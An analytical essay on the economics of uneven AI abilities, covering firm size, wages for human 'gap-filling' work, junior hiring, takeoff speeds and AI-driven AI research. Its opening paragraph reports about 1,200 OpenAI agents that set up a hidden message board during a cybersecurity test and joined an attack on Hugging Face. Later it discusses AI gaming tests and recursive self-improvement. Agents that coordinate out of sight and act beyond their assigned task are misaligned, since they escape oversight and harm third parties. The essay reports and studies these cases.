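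In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another set up their own message board during a cybersecurity test. They exchanged some 70,000 messages and came to share false beliefs about how the test would be scored, and about 700 of them joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. Imas and colleagues cite this as a breakdown of coordination, but it also shows that hundreds of agents can organise themselves without a manager. The failure was in keeping the agents to their assigned task, which would matter just as much to a firm.

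Developers still struggle to train AI agents to work together. Imas and colleagues cite an interview with Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, who said that agents in training easily end up working independently instead of dividing up the job. He attributed less than 10% of recent breakthroughs at the frontier to agents working together.

### Could several AI systems fill one another's gaps?

People's advantage over minimal AGI comes from their variety, so they might lose much of that advantage if firms could rent a variety of AI systems. Imas and colleagues mention specialised AI models when they define the mixes of skills a team can reach, but their economic model includes only one type of AI, even in the appendices.

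Their formula can still be applied to such a case. Suppose one AI scores 12 at coding and 1 at writing, and another scores the reverse. Alone, each has a competence of 1.85, barely more than a human specialist's. Together they reach 6.5, compared with 5 for a team of human coders and writers. The pair would produce more per worker than the human team as long as its coordination stayed above about 0.6, a value within the range based on Ord's work.

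Different AI systems may coordinate less well than copies of the same one. Copies can share all their working material, including half-finished code, and interpret it the same way. Systems from different developers have to explain their work to each other in messages and files, much as people do.

A set of systems also can't make up for a weakness they all share. If the job needs a third skill and both AIs score 1 at it, their combined competence is 2.3. Adding a system that scores 1, 1 and 12 on the three skills would raise it to 4.7.

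A firm can use a second AI system to fill a gap in the first only if the second is good at the missing task. A specialised system could plausibly fix the malformed 3D models that spoiled many of the AI's freelance projects. On other tasks, the leading models probably share many weaknesses because they are trained on much the same text and similar problems. No combination of systems can supply a licensed reviewer's signature or a client's trust in a particular person.

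### What AI-native firms look like

Imas and colleagues expect AI at its present level to make new firms smaller, and to change whom existing firms employ more than how large those firms are. They cite *AI-Native Firms*, a 2026 working paper by Kim and Koning, which reports that startups built around AI from the beginning employ 25% fewer people than other startups of the same age. These startups also have roughly 15% lower shares of entry-level workers and managers, and fewer layers of management.

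Research has found that software developers who use AI work in smaller groups, and in one experiment individuals with AI produced work as good as that of two-person teams without it. Established firms that adopt AI seem to need fewer people for routine work, but their total employment hasn't fallen.

We can't tell from the comparison between startups how much of the difference AI caused. Founders who build on AI may choose products that need fewer people, or have less money to hire with. The smaller share of managers is also hard to reconcile with the model, in which coordinators become more valuable than specialists as AI gets better at coding and writing. A possible explanation is that engineers now coordinate AI agents as part of their job, so the firm needs fewer people with the title of manager.

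Evidence from freelance websites has a similar problem. The number of jobs and freelancers' earnings both fell after AI arrived, and the remaining jobs became more complex. Imas and colleagues see this as support for their model, because freelancers work alone and can't draw on a team's variety of skills. But freelance jobs also tend to be self-contained and clearly specified, and AI is good at such jobs whether or not coordination matters.

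Headcount is also a poor measure of firm size in this model, because a firm's size includes its AI copies. A company that replaces five of its 20 employees with 30 AI agents cuts its staff by a quarter but grows from 20 workers to 45. To tell whether AI is making firms smaller, researchers would need to know how much AI each firm runs as well as how many people it employs. Imas and colleagues recommend tracking firms' spending on AI alongside their payrolls.

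## Who fills the gaps and what they are paid

Cheap code and text should raise the pay of people who do what AI can't. In the two-task economy of coding and nursing, with σ at 0.5, coders and nurses each start with half of all income. Suppose AI then produces ten times as much code while the number of nurses stays the same. Total output rises by 82%. In a competitive market, nurses earn what additional nursing adds to output:

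0.5 × (total output / nursing output)^(1/σ)

Their pay more than triples, from 0.5 to 1.65. Total earnings from code fall to a third of what they were, although there is ten times as much code.

If the coders whom AI replaces all retrain as nurses, the number of nurses doubles, but each still earns 2.8 times the original amount. The extra competition reduces nurses' pay fairly little because people as a group remain scarce compared with code. Competition may lower pay more in a single occupation. If anyone can learn a job in a week, people who have lost better jobs will take it until it pays no more than their other options. The years of training that nursing requires slow this down, and licensing laws can prevent it.

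The higher pay may not last, either, because AI may learn the missing skill. The effect on pay would then depend on whether people and AI can combine what they know.

### Passing on whole or partial solutions

*The Turing Valley* (Ide and Talamàs, 2026) models production as solving problems that each require two kinds of knowledge. In software, these could be programming and knowledge of the client's business. A "worker" tries each problem first and passes the unsolved ones to a "solver". A person or an AI can fill either role. Nobody can tell how hard a problem is without trying it, so a firm can't send each one directly to whoever would solve it.

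The outcome depends on how the worker and the solver communicate. With additive communication, the solver has to be able to solve the whole problem alone, while with superadditive communication, the solver can supply just the part the worker lacks. Suppose an AI has written a payroll program but misunderstood how the client pays overtime. If an accountant can explain the rule and the AI then corrects the program, they have combined two partial solutions. If the solver has to rewrite the program, an accountant who knows the rule but can't program is unable to help.

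Ide and Talamàs illustrate the model with people who score 0.5 on the first kind of knowledge and 0.6 on the second. The difficulty of problems varies evenly between 0 and 1 on each kind, so a person working alone solves 0.5 × 0.6, or 30%, of them. An AI at (0.9, 0.2) would solve 18%. Together, their success rate would be

additive: 0.30 + 0.18 − 0.10 = 0.38

superadditive: 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54

The 0.10 is the share of problems that both can solve, which would otherwise count twice. The 0.54 uses the better score on each kind of knowledge.

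If the AI tries the problems first, a person's pay is

(team's success rate − AI's success rate) / (c × (1 − AI's success rate))

Here c is the time she spends on a referred problem, as a fraction of the time it takes to handle one from start to finish. When c is 0.5, she can answer two requests for help in the time one whole problem would take, so her pay is twice the chance that she can help when the AI is stuck. If a solved problem is worth 1, her pay with additive communication is 0.20 / 0.41, or 0.49.

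People can also try the work first and ask the AI for help. Competition makes firms choose whichever arrangement pays people most. The table shows the result for several AIs.

| AI's knowledge | Problems AI solves alone | Pay, additive | Pay, superadditive |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| (0.9, 0.2) | 18% | 0.49 | 0.88 |
| (1, 0.2) | 20% | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| (0.9, 0.4) | 36% | 0.33 | 0.56 |
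| (0.9, 0.6) | 54% | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| (1, 0) | 0% | 0.60 | 1.20 |
| (1, 1) | 100% | 0.65 | 0.65 |

Improving AI where it is already strong raises pay with either kind of communication. When the AI's programming improves from 0.9 to 1, it solves some problems alone that it used to refer to a person. The person didn't know enough programming to solve those problems, so she now wastes less time on them. If the two can combine partial solutions, they can also solve some problems together that they couldn't before.

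When AI improves at tasks it does badly, the person working with it earns less if the two can combine partial solutions. The team could already solve every problem the AI stops referring, so all the work the person loses is useful work. With additive communication, the AI stops referring some problems she could solve and some she couldn't, so her pay can rise or fall. In the table, her pay falls to 0.33, by which point firms prefer to have people go first, and then rises slightly to 0.35.

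Ide and Talamàs's July 2026 revision of the model makes it easier to see how pay can rise. A referred problem now takes as long as a new one, so a person's pay equals her success rate on the problems AI refers to her. Suppose AI solves 40 of every 100 problems and refers the other 60, of which she can solve 20. She earns 20/60, or 0.33. The AI then improves and takes over five of the problems she could solve and 20 that neither could. It now refers 35 problems, she solves 15 of them, and her pay rises to 0.43. Pay rises whenever AI takes over a larger share of the problems that neither could solve than of the problems that only the person could solve.

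So researchers can't judge the value of people's work just by how much they add to AI's test scores. In the example, adding a person used to raise the success rate from 40% to 60% and now raises it from 65% to 80%. She adds 15 points instead of 20, yet her time is worth more. Ide and Talamàs cite an experiment by Merali in which more than 500 professionals each worked with one of 13 AI models. Larger models did better alone, but people working with them did not do much better than people working with smaller ones, so the gap between AI alone and AI with a person narrowed. That alone doesn't show that the professionals' time had become less valuable.

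### Is uneven AI better for pay?

In the January version, Ide and Talamàs also find that if people and AI can combine partial solutions, and people are strong enough at one kind of knowledge, the best AI for labour income is deliberately jagged, with perfect knowledge of the other kind and no knowledge of theirs. In the table, people earn 1.20 with such an AI, compared with 0.65 with a general AI.

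If they can pass on only whole solutions and people are weak enough at one kind of knowledge, general AI is best. People then try the problems first and hand the ones they can't solve to an AI that can solve anything. The difference in the table is small, 0.65 compared with 0.60. Jagged AI would be better if people could solve more than a third of the problems alone.

These results call for some caution because Ide and Talamàs left them out of the July revision, and the numbers depend heavily on the assumption that referrals take half as long as new problems. Under that assumption, even an AI that could solve nothing would double a person's pay to 0.60 by halving the time she spends on each problem. If referrals took as long as new problems, no AI in the table would raise pay above 0.30 with additive communication.

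Two other assumptions raise people's pay in the model. The first is that computing power is plentiful, so people keep all the gains from working with AI. If it were scarce, its owners would keep those gains instead. The second is that the price of output stays the same however much AI produces, whereas in the example by Imas and colleagues a falling price cut even the coordinators' pay.

Researchers have hardly measured which kind of communication is closer to reality. Ide and Talamàs quote the mathematician Terence Tao, who finds AI tools very bad at producing partial progress. Code reviewers have a similar problem when they can't tell where the errors are and have to read everything. Both cases look more like additive communication. If so, closing AI's gaps may do less harm to pay than many people fear, and making its unfinished work easier to use would raise pay straight away.

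### A ceiling on pay

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, considers a world in which AI can do any work if it has enough computing power. People can still earn wages there, because computing power costs money. But nobody will pay a person more than it would cost to have a computer do the same work:

highest hourly wage = computing needed to replace an hour of work × price of computing

Suppose $30 of computing power, energy and robot time can replace an hour of an electrician's work. An electrician can then charge at most $30 an hour, however rich the rest of the economy becomes. Wages have no such ceiling while AI can't do the work, so filling a gap can pay very well.

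The ceiling also applies to work that people keep. Restrepo separates bottleneck work, which has to expand for the economy to keep growing without the price of that work soaring, from supplementary work, which doesn't. He suggests energy production and science as bottlenecks, and hospitality and the arts as supplementary work. AI eventually does at least some of every kind of bottleneck work. People may keep some supplementary work entirely to themselves, but only because they do it for less than the computing would cost.

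How people's pay reaches the ceiling depends on what was holding AI back. If computing power was too scarce, people's pay rises to the cost of replacing them before AI takes over the last task that needs their skill, so there is no sudden drop. If nobody knew how to make AI do the task, people may earn a large premium until somebody finds out, and then lose it at once. People are in this second position when AI lacks a skill altogether, so the premium may vanish before someone who spends years learning the skill has finished.

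Restrepo is more optimistic about total pay. He shows that workers as a group would earn at least as much as before AI, because otherwise some of them could do better by working without it. This assumes they wouldn't have to compete with AI for land or energy, and a worker whose skill lost its premium could still earn less. Wages would also shrink towards zero as a share of all income.

### When the gap is only checking

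Some of the work in these gaps is badly paid from the start. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described how designers of industrial plants automated what they could and left the rest to the operators. The operators had to watch a machine that rarely failed, a task people do badly, and take over when it did. But people who seldom run a plant by hand lose the skill they need to take over. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable automated systems might require the most operator training.

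People who check AI's work face similar difficulties. Tawil (2026) points out in *The AI Labor Debate* that even if a model is right 99% of the time, people may still have to check everything it produces. A checker who approves all of it without reading is also right 99% of the time. Her employer can't easily tell her apart from a careful colleague, so the employer has little reason to pay more for care until a serious mistake gets through.

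There may also be too many candidates. Tawil gives the example of a shop that replaces four cashiers with four self-service checkouts and one employee to oversee them. Output per worker rises, but all four cashiers could do the one remaining job, so whoever gets it can't bargain for higher pay.

*Ghost Work* (2019), by the anthropologist Mary Gray and the computer scientist Siddharth Suri, describes people who fill such gaps out of sight. Through online platforms, they label images, review offensive posts or compare two photos of a driver when software can't decide whether they match. They earn a fee for each task and nothing for the time they spend looking for the next one. Companies need this work, but they can replace any particular worker because so many people can compete for it online. This low-paid labour makes up for what the software can't do, at the workers' expense.

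Licensing can greatly raise the pay for checking AI's work. An engineer may spend all day reading AI's calculations, but if only licensed engineers can approve a building, her employer can't replace her with an unlicensed worker from an online platform.

### Who will train the next checkers?

Senior engineers can check AI-written code because they spent years writing code themselves. If AI does the junior work, fewer people will get that practice.

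Training also becomes more expensive for firms. For example, a junior lawyer might earn $60,000 a year, take up $20,000 of her senior colleagues' time and produce routine drafts worth $50,000. Training her then costs the firm $30,000 a year. If AI can produce the same drafts for $5,000, hers are worth only $5,000, and the cost rises to $75,000. The firm recovers this only if she stays, and a rival that trains nobody can hire her away. Each firm may then prefer to recruit experienced lawyers, even though all of them would benefit if more people learned the job.

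Juniors could accept lower pay while they learn, as apprentices do, or governments could cover part of the cost of training them. AI may also be a good teacher. A developer hired in 2026 may not be ready for senior work until the mid-2030s, when AI's work might no longer need checking. But if AI still has the same gaps, firms won't be able to fix the shortage of experienced workers quickly, because people need years to gain experience.

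Future checkers may not need to know how to code. According to Ide and Talamàs, if people and AI can combine partial solutions, a person gains nothing from learning programming that the AI already knows better. If they can share only complete solutions, the person has to solve the problem herself when the AI fails, so learning to program can still be worthwhile.

### What has happened to young workers

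The best-known evidence that firms are hiring fewer juniors is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). It uses records from ADP, a payroll company, covering 3.5 to 5 million American employees a month from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorts occupations into five groups by how easily language models could automate their tasks.

Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace:

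0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81

By the same measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew by about 6%, so AI has not caused widespread job losses. The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people, rather than because more of them left or lost their jobs.

The details fit the idea that AI does junior work and leaves the gaps to senior people. The declines were in occupations where people mostly have AI do tasks rather than help with them. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), a summary of the new results by Brynjolfsson and his colleagues, adds that young people lost ground in occupations based on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, while experienced workers gained in occupations based on knowledge from practice. But the changes have come in employment rather than base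 pay, so there is little sign yet of a premium for filling the gaps. Bonuses and shares, which base pay leaves out, might show one.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. Some of the differences between exposed and other occupations began before ChatGPT, and the gap is larger in the ADP data than in national surveys. Education is the most serious complication. Employment of young people in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. Allowing for the share of graduates in each occupation halved that gap to nine points and left it only weakly significant. Something unrelated to AI may have reduced demand for graduates, or AI may have reduced it by doing the kind of work that graduates learned to do at university.

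*The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) offers remote work as another explanation. Lambert and Schindler studied 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the US, the UK, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. Many occupations exposed to AI are also easy to do from home, so the effects of AI and remote work are hard to separate. When they estimated both together, the effect of remote work remained, while that of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

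Remote work could plausibly hurt juniors most, because they need more supervision and learn by working beside experienced colleagues (The Irish Times, 2026). Allwork.Space (2026) describes a study of software engineers at a large American firm, who got 18.3% more feedback on their code when they worked in the office. Younger engineers benefited most. The timing also fits. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* points out that junior hiring began its relative decline in early 2022, several months before ChatGPT. The economist Joshua Mask found that new workers earned less in occupations exposed to remote work, but that exposure to AI had no consistent negative effect on their pay (Temple University, 2026).

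But remote work doesn't seem to explain everything. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues allowed for it, using Lambert and Schindler's own measure, the 18-point difference fell only to 15. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, also cites other studies that found less hiring of young people in exposed jobs in the US and the UK. The two groups may disagree partly because they measure different things. Lambert and Schindler look at new hires and job advertisements in four countries up to 2025, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues count employees in one country up to June 2026. The gap also kept growing after July 2025, which an explanation based on remote work would have to account for.

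Both explanations could be partly right. Forked Lightning suggests that remote work turned routine office work into tasks a machine could read, which made it easier to hand over to AI. Garicano and colleagues would call a job made up of such tasks a weak bundle.

The cause affects what firms can do about the supply of future checkers. If it is mostly remote work, they could train more juniors by bringing people back to the office, without giving up AI. If it is mostly AI, returning to the office won't make juniors' drafts more valuable, and someone will have to pay the higher cost of training them.

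## How long the specialised stage would last

Most gaps will close before anyone has learned to fill them if general systems arrive a few months after AI has reshaped coding and writing, but people could build whole careers filling them if general systems take 15 years.

### Would weaker AI change the economy first?

Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both study the dangers of advanced AI, have long disagreed about whether AI will transform the economy before it reaches its full power. Christiano expects the transformation to begin some years before that point. In 2018 he predicted that world output would double within four years before it first doubled within one, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. Output now grows roughly 3% a year and doubles about every 25 years, while doubling in four years takes growth of 19% a year. Christiano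 reasons that anyone who can build a remarkable machine could have built a slightly worse one a little earlier, and that the worse one would still be worth a lot. But he gives a sudden takeoff a chance of about one in three.

In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky replies that a nearly complete invention can be nearly useless. He points out that no cryptocurrency with 95% of Bitcoin's ideas launched a year earlier and handled a tenth as many transactions. He also expects laws and habits to hold weaker systems back. Flawless machine translation might come years before general AI, for example, but most barriers to foreign trade and hiring would remain, because language is only one of them. The economy could then stay on its usual path until an AI is powerful enough to get around such obstacles.

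Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagree about what evolution shows. Human brains differ little in design from those of chimpanzees, yet only humans build nuclear power stations. Yudkowsky infers that a small change in design can add a huge range of abilities at once. Christiano answers that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so it left easy improvements unused. He expects AI companies to find such improvements early because they want their systems to be useful.

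If he is right, holes in AI's abilities shouldn't last long either. Developers would fix every weakness that is cheap to fix, which would produce well-rounded systems, and the years of rapid growth he describes would come from AI that is a little weak at everything. An AI that excelled only at coding and writing could hardly double world output in four years, since even free cognitive work of every kind at most doubled output in the earlier example with three equal inputs.

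Yudkowsky's account fits jagged AI better. He describes systems like GPT-3 as learning shallow patterns from huge datasets, which makes them strong where such data exist. He thinks somebody could still find a design that generalises as widely as people do. If that happened, the specialised stage would have little effect on the economy and would end abruptly.

Events so far fit parts of both accounts. AI has improved fairly steadily on many tests, as Christiano would expect, and programmers with AI tools make far more commits. But the number of software releases they make has risen much less, and world output is far from doubling in four years. Models are also still much better at some tasks than others, although their developers have strong reasons to fix the weaknesses.

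### From a fifth of the tasks to all of them

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, turns the question into one of distance and speed. He starts the clock when AI could readily take over 20% of cognitive tasks, measured by their economic value in 2020, and stops it when AI could take over all of them. "Readily" means that firms would profit from using AI for the task and could make the necessary changes within a year. He measures the distance in effective compute:

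effective compute = quality of software × computing per dollar × dollars spent on the largest training run

Davidson's best guess is that training an AI for all the tasks takes 10,000 times as much effective compute as training one for the first fifth of them, though he finds anything from ten times to 100 million times plausible. The evidence is thin. GPT-3 took about 300 times as much computing to train as GPT-2, and Davidson guesses that two more improvements of that size might be enough, which would make the gap about 90,000 times. A comparison of brain size with IQ suggests a gap of only about 100 times. If AI can learn months-long tasks only by practising on months-long examples, the gap could be more than 100,000 times.

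A factor of 10,000 is four factors of ten. If effective compute grows by half a factor of ten a year, or about threefold, closing the gap takes

4 / 0.5 = 8 years

AI can shorten the specialised stage by helping with the research. Davidson's fuller model gives about five years under his best-guess assumptions, and a median of about three years across many simulations with different assumptions. The stage lasts less than ten months in a tenth of the simulations and more than 12 years in another tenth. These figures leave out simulations in which AI doesn't reach the last task by 2100.

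Three years is too short to train a senior engineer, but a firm that dismissed its reviewers could badly damage itself in that time. The median for AI research tasks is longer, at 4.3 years, because AI probably reaches a fifth of those tasks earlier. This fits the argument in *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* that developers put most of their effort into automating AI research and leave unrelated skills for later. The specialised stage could be long for AI researchers and much shorter for people whose work developers have not yet tried to automate.

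Davidson's model is less suited to jagged AI because it includes software and computing but not data. In the model, enough effective compute eventually closes every gap, but a bigger training run may not help if an AI lacks a skill because nobody has recorded how people do it. The model also leaves out the delay between developing an AI and putting it to use, so firms could face the gaps for longer than his figures suggest.

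### AI that builds AI

Much of AI research is coding, so a system that excels at coding could help build a general one. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. By March 2028 it wants a system that chooses its own research questions and needs less supervision, according to Fortune (2026). A system that could design and develop its successor entirely on its own would be capable of recursive self-improvement. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes this as neither achieved nor inevitable.

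Christiano expects AI to be mediocre at improving itself before it is great at it. Yudkowsky answers with a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out if each round produces 0.999 times as many neutrons as the last and grows if it produces 1.001 times as many. After 10,000 rounds, the first reaction has almost vanished and the second is about 22,000 times as large. A small improvement could therefore have a very large effect if AI research is close to a similar threshold.

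Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, calculates where that threshold lies. He asks when AI progress would keep speeding up with no extra computers or researchers, which he calls a software-driven intelligence explosion. His model uses these symbols:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| A | Level of AI technology |
| R | Total research output |
| L | Amount of work human researchers supply |
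| X | Amount of work AI supplies, in the same units |
| α | Capability: the share of research tasks AI can do |
| σ | Elasticity of substitution between research tasks |
| β | How quickly new ideas get harder to find as A rises |
| λ | How much extra research output speeds up progress, after allowing for duplicated work |
| μ | How quickly the share of tasks only people can do shrinks as A rises |
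| η | How quickly efficiency, the research output per unit of computing, rises with A |

AI technology improves at the rate

growth of A = δ × R^λ × A^(−β)

where δ is a constant. More research speeds up progress, but each advance makes the next one harder to find.

The tasks left to people put a ceiling on research, however much work AI supplies:

highest R = L / (1 − α)^(1/(1−σ))

This is the earlier formula for an economy in which displaced workers move to the tasks AI can't do. With σ at 0.61, Tadepalli's central value, an AI that can do half the tasks raises research to at most 5.9 times what people could do alone, and one that can do 90% of them raises it to at most about 370 times.

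Suppose AI learns half of the research tasks and then only gets better at those. Progress at first becomes up to 5.9 times as fast, but that ceiling does not rise, and ideas keep getting harder to find. If λ and β are both 1, growth returns to its original rate by the time A reaches 5.9 times its starting level. Progress could stall in this way if AI kept getting better at coding but never learned to choose good research questions.

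To avoid stalling, AI has to meet two conditions:

efficiency: λη / β > 1

capability: λμ / ((1 − σ)β) > 1

When the total amount of research done doubles, both the work AI can supply with the same computers and the ceiling set by the remaining human tasks have to more than double. Learning new tasks isn't enough without greater efficiency, because firms would only spread the same computing power over more tasks. Progress eventually depends on whichever of the two, AI's work or the ceiling, grows by the smaller factor.

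Tadepalli estimates the efficiency ratio from how fast AI has become cheaper to run or train at a fixed level of performance, compared with the growth of research staff:

0.92 / 0.86 = 1.07

Both numbers are yearly growth rates on a logarithmic scale. The ratio is barely above the threshold, so even if the loop sustained itself, it would speed up slowly at first. In the long run, doubling all the research done so far would raise the growth rate by only about 5%.

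The capability ratio is 3.45, which leaves a wider margin. Tadepalli gets it from METR's time horizons, attributing a little under half of their growth to better software rather than more computing. To account for uncertainty, he then draws 200,000 sets of assumptions. Both conditions hold in 49% of them, only the capability condition in 37%, only the efficiency condition in 7%, and neither in the remaining 7%. He warns that the data are too poor to treat 49% as the probability of an explosion, since his sources for efficiency alone differ by a factor of ten.

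The tasks left to people look like a minor obstacle in these results because Tadepalli assumes that a model can do every research task up to a certain length and none that are longer. On this assumption, each time METR's time horizon doubles, AI takes over about 60% of the work that only people could do before. The assumption hardly suits jagged AI, since real models fail at some short tasks and succeed at some long ones. If choosing a promising experiment takes a researcher ten minutes and AI still does it badly, a longer time horizon does little to help predict when people will stop being needed for it.

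The model also leaves out the computing needed to run experiments, which many economists expect to be a bottleneck even if AI does all the thinking, so it may overestimate how fast research would progress. But it may underestimate the effect of better research judgement, because an AI that chose research directions far better than any person would count only as an efficiency gain.

### How much AI research does AI do now?

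AI companies publish figures on how much of their own research AI does, but the figures are hard to compare. Tadepalli describes an index that Anthropic published in September 2026. Anthropic divided its model research into 378 kinds of task, gave more weight to those that take more staff time, and rated how far AI had taken over each. By this measure, Claude "led" less than 1% of the work in February and 26% in August, under human supervision. Anthropic had its own models do the rating and published only the totals, so outsiders can't check which tasks Claude leads.

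The index suggests slower progress than Tadepalli's method does. At the pace he takes from METR, the share of research that only people can do would fall to about 28% of its starting level in six months. On the index, the share that Claude doesn't lead fell only from about 99% to 74% over six months. Using that slower rate in his formula, while keeping his other numbers, lowers the capability ratio from 3.45 to about 0.8. The loop would then stall because of the tasks left to people. Two readings are a weak basis for a trend, and Anthropic may be slow to hand over work that Claude could already do. But the difference between the two rates is large enough to make the 3.45 doubtful.

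OpenAI's figures for the previous six months show that more than half of its agents' successful tasks of four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*. The agents mostly wrote code, ran evaluations, fixed equipment problems and monitored experiments, and did little high-level planning. OpenAI's success-rate charts leave out tasks with uncertain outcomes, as The Rundown AI points out, so they don't show how often the agents succeed overall.

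Activity at OpenAI has grown a lot. Agents ran for about 3.1 working days for every eight hours a person worked, and in August researchers who run experiments ran a record number per person. But OpenAI's supply of computing power also grew, which could explain much of the increase. The company wrote that overall progress "likely won't keep pace with these specific metrics", as Gear Live (2026) reports.

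Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested the quality of AI research more directly in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers had much the same outcome. Two papers are too few to estimate a success rate, and people's first attempts at research often fail too. Still, these results are what we would expect from AI that codes well but judges research badly.

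Human code review has become the constraint inside Anthropic as Claude writes more of the code, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The company calls this a case of Amdahl's law. Estimates differ on how much such constraints slow AI research as a whole. Anthropic estimates that overall progress would double only if AI sped up the company's staff about ten times as much as it does now, which would mean about 40-fold if today's speed-up is fourfold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* discusses this estimate and guesses that a fivefold speed-up would be enough.

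These estimates may be closer than they look. If Amdahl's law described the whole of AI research, speeding up staff work 40-fold would double the pace of progress if that work took up 51% of the time, and speeding it up fivefold would be enough if it took up 63%. A modest disagreement about how much of research depends on people's time can therefore lead to an eightfold difference in how much AI would have to speed up their work.

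*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham et al., 2026) concludes that the feedback loops are not yet strong enough to sustain themselves. Evidence from inside the companies fits that conclusion, but it is poor. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D"* (2026), Anthropic judged how well its AI could automate research in early 2026 mainly by surveying 16 of its own staff, because most of the tests had become too easy for the model. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, warns in *When AI Builds AI* that outsiders depend almost entirely on what companies choose to release. Outsiders might therefore not notice when the loops become strong enough.

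### Would an automated researcher fill the other gaps?

Even an explosion in AI research might leave gaps elsewhere in the economy, because α covers only research tasks. An AI that could do all of them might still be unable to win over a client or run a kindergarten class. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues that such gaps would last because AI gets good at what it can practise. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it, so Reed expects AI that improves itself inside a data centre to improve more on tests than at the work those tests are meant to measure.

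Coding is unusual in Reed's account because the text on GitHub is the work itself. The text available to models about raising money for a company or negotiating a ceasefire is mostly description and advice. Learning from it is like learning chess from commentary without seeing any games. Better learning methods need less data, but Reed points out that they still need some, and for many tasks there may be none.

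Simulating the work could get around this only if the simulation included a reliable test of success. Reed doubts that automated researchers could judge success in work they don't yet understand. Even in coding, he writes, project maintainers would reject almost half of the SWE-bench answers that automatic graders accept. For a new product, the information needed to judge success may not exist until real customers decide whether to buy it.

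Arvind Narayanan makes a similar argument in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, an April 2025 exchange with Ajeya Cotra, who then worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He thinks AI will have to learn many jobs inside real organisations, and that costly mistakes will slow this down. A bad paragraph from an AI research assistant does little harm, but people are less willing to let an AI practise by spending their money.

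Cotra thinks skills may carry over from easy domains to hard ones. After ten million attempts at various video games, an AI might need only 10,000 examples of long real-world work, rather than ten million, to become a lawyer. She suspects that AI is unreliable because it lacks one or two abilities, such as noticing its own mistakes and learning from few examples. If developers added these abilities, many gaps could close at once. She also thinks developers are aiming for this and may put little effort into fixing individual products in the meantime.

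Reed doubts that researchers could perfect an AI's ability to learn without testing it on varied real problems. This is the weakest step in his argument, because developers can invent unfamiliar problems that have clear answers. The rapid rise in scores on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles suggests that AI can get better at unfamiliar problems before it meets them in real work. But a player of those puzzles quickly finds out whether a move has worked, and an AI dealing with a difficult client may not find out so quickly.

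Both Reed and people who think developers can close any gap they aim at would expect scores on workflow tests to rise, so the past year's gains can't settle their disagreement. Narayanan suggests a better test, in which developers build a real-world skill almost entirely in the laboratory and then see whether it works outside. The skill could be driving, planning a wedding or drafting a legal complaint after talking to the client. If it worked, he would count that strongly against his view.

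### How long each gap might last

The speed of feedback limits how quickly AI can learn from practice. Suppose an AI needs 20 rounds of trial and correction to master a task. If each round is an automated test that takes ten minutes, it can finish in under four hours. If each is a product launch that takes three months to judge, it needs five years, and if each is a merger that takes three years to judge, it needs 60 years. Using the AI in a thousand firms at once gives it a thousand times as many examples in each round, but the rounds take just as long. Old records could replace some rounds if they show both what firms did and how it turned out.

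Poor checking of AI-written code could therefore be one of the shorter-lived gaps. Every time a reviewer corrects a payroll program, she creates an example of the skill the AI lacks, and faults in such programs often show up within weeks. A company that sells coding tools could collect millions of these corrections if its customers agreed to share them. Reed expects firms that hold this kind of data to become more powerful, so some customers may refuse or charge a high price. Faults that take years to appear would be harder to learn from.

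Knowledge that only an absent colleague has is harder to collect, because it differs between firms and some of it becomes outdated. A better model would lack it too, though one that learned quickly on the job could gather it from staff and retain it. This gap could close quickly if Cotra is right about a few missing abilities, and slowly if Narayanan is right that AI has to learn each organisation from the inside.

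The need for a licensed engineer's signature depends on the law rather than on practice, so it could outlast the arrival of general systems.

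## Specialised systems first compared with general systems first

Suppose general systems become available 15 years from now. If jagged AI has already reshaped the economy, they will arrive in a society that has changed a great deal and has years of practice with AI. Otherwise, if AI has had little effect by then, that society will be much like today's. Keeping the date the same in both cases separates the effects of which kind of AI comes first from the effects of when general systems arrive.

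### Fifteen years of uneven AI

*The first type of transformative AI?* (2025), from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes a "turbocharged economy" in which AI carries out increasingly ambitious tasks and many industries grow faster. Research speeds up but still needs people. Society learns by trial and error how to manage AI agents of roughly human ability. There are more billionaires, and many people lose their jobs. AI that rapidly improves itself comes only later. In such a world, a payroll software company might employ few programmers but many people who visit clients, test new versions and take responsibility for mistakes.

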